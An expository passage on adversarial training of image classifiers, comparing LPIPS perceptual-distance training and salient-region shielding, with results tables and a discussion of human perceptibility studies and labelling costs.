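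### A ball in perceptual distance

Another option is to keep one budget but measure it differently. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) train against all images within a given LPIPS distance of the original. To compute that distance, they pass both images through a network, rescale the activations in its layers, join them into one long list φ and take the l_2 distance between the two lists:

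$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\|_2.$$

The set of images within a given distance has no simple shape, so ordinary PGD can't easily return to it after each step. One of their attacks instead maximises

$$\mathrm{loss}(x')-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows beyond it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image within the limit. Training uses a faster version of the attack.

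They tested the resulting network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five attacks that it hadn't trained against, including recolouring and small distortions of shape. It gave the original label after every attack for 32.5% of photographs, compared with 12.3% for l_2 training and 0.5% for l_infinity training. LPIPS training therefore covers many harmless changes that an l_p ball leaves out.

The goal was robustness to changes that people can't see. An invisible change leaves the human label the same, so training on it can't teach the model a wrong answer. Laidlaw and colleagues checked how well LPIPS captures visibility by asking paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about seven kinds of attack, and LPIPS matched their judgements well.

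But the study was about how noticeable the changes were, not which class people saw afterwards. The robust accuracy scores don't show how the network responds to images that people relabel. On MNIST, even training at safe budgets made networks miss more of the larger changes.

A distance that matched human labels exactly would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so any LPIPS ball can contain images that belong to a different class. Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes compute the distance with the same network being trained. If that network responds too little to the stroke that turns a 3 into a 5, it places the two images close together, and training then teaches it to label both as a 3. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS with AlexNet, an older network used in earlier work, couldn't separate changes that keep the human label from those that alter it. They judged from the images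 that LPIPS with an adversarially trained network could.

### Shielding the object

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, restrict where the attacker may make changes. They mark the salient parts of each training image, those that matter for its class, with a mask M that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. They then multiply each change δ from the usual PGD attack by the mask's opposite:

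$$\delta'=\delta\,(1-M).$$

The attacker can therefore alter the branch behind a bird in a photograph, but not the bird itself. Redgrave and Czajka wanted to preserve brittle but useful details that adversarial training removes. The method should also prevent some wrong labels, because an attacker who can't change the bird can't turn it into another species.

For the bird photographs, they used hand-drawn outlines. They also computed masks from the gradient of an adversarially trained network. Each mask marks the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half of the gradient's total size. The table compares PGD training with shielded training, giving accuracy on unaltered images and then under AutoAttack at 8/255. The attacker in these tests could change the whole image.

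| Images and network | PGD training | Shielded training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 28.4% | 82.3% / 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.9% / 45.5% | 86.1% / 36.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.0% / 14.8% | 59.0% / 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 57.4% / 17.2% | 63.9% / 13.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, human outlines | 34.6% / 4.6% | 52.3% / 5.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, computed masks | 34.6% / 4.6% | 57.2% / 1.6% |

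Accuracy on unaltered images rises in all six rows, but robust accuracy at 8/255 falls in four, so the title is too strong for attacks of that size. At 1/255, the shielded networks beat the PGD-trained ones in every case.

The largest gain in robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, is also measured against a weak baseline. The shielded network reached 35.1%, but Addepalli and colleagues reached 48.7% using ordinary PGD training with the same kind of network, dataset and attack.

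Redgrave and Czajka didn't test the networks on images that people had relabelled. Shielding the existing object also wouldn't always preserve the label. If the mask covers only the ink of a handwritten 3, the attacker can't erase any of it but can still brighten the background pixels that would close the 3 into an 8. The mask would also have to cover the places where a new stroke could change the digit, and finding those places requires knowing what people would see.

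PART, a related method that Redgrave and Czajka compare with theirs, instead reduces the attacker's budget outside the important regions, so the attack concentrates on the object. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 80.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 34.9% under attack at 8/255, close to the shielded network's scores. Because protecting the object and attacking it gave such similar scores, the scores are weak evidence of whether either method makes a network follow changes to the object.

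### Noticing a change is not relabelling it

Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether they could tell that a picture had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs of birds, each in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but noticed most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

Participants knew that some pictures were altered, had seen examples, and could compare several versions of the same bird. The rates are therefore probably higher than in ordinary viewing, but they are still evidence against calling 8/255 imperceptible, as Addepalli and colleagues do for the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs.

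The study doesn't show where human labels change, because participants didn't have to say what the picture showed. A person can notice a grainy pattern over a hummingbird and still see a hummingbird, so the visibility limit is a cautious estimate of the distance at which labels change. A budget below that limit should avoid wrong training labels, but it also leaves out many visible changes that a good classifier should withstand.

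### The cost of asking people

Apart from the 500 relabelled digits, these methods estimate where the human label changes without asking people what they see in the altered images. Other remedies don't ask people either. Helper-based training for images takes its labels from an ordinary network, and balanced training for text assumes that swapping a word for its antonym changes the correct answer.

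The estimate is least reliable, when it comes from a network, for the changes that network ignores, which are the ones an invariance-based attack exploits. Human labels don't have this weakness, but adversarial training needs far too many of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and training makes a new attacked version of each one in every pass. Over 110 passes, that makes 5.5 million images, or 27.5 million judgements if five people label each. Another network would need new labels, because PGD tailors its images to the network being trained.

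Researchers can reuse the labelled images from the MNIST attack, but 500 of them cover very little of the space around the 60,000 training digits. The attack also doesn't work on photographs.
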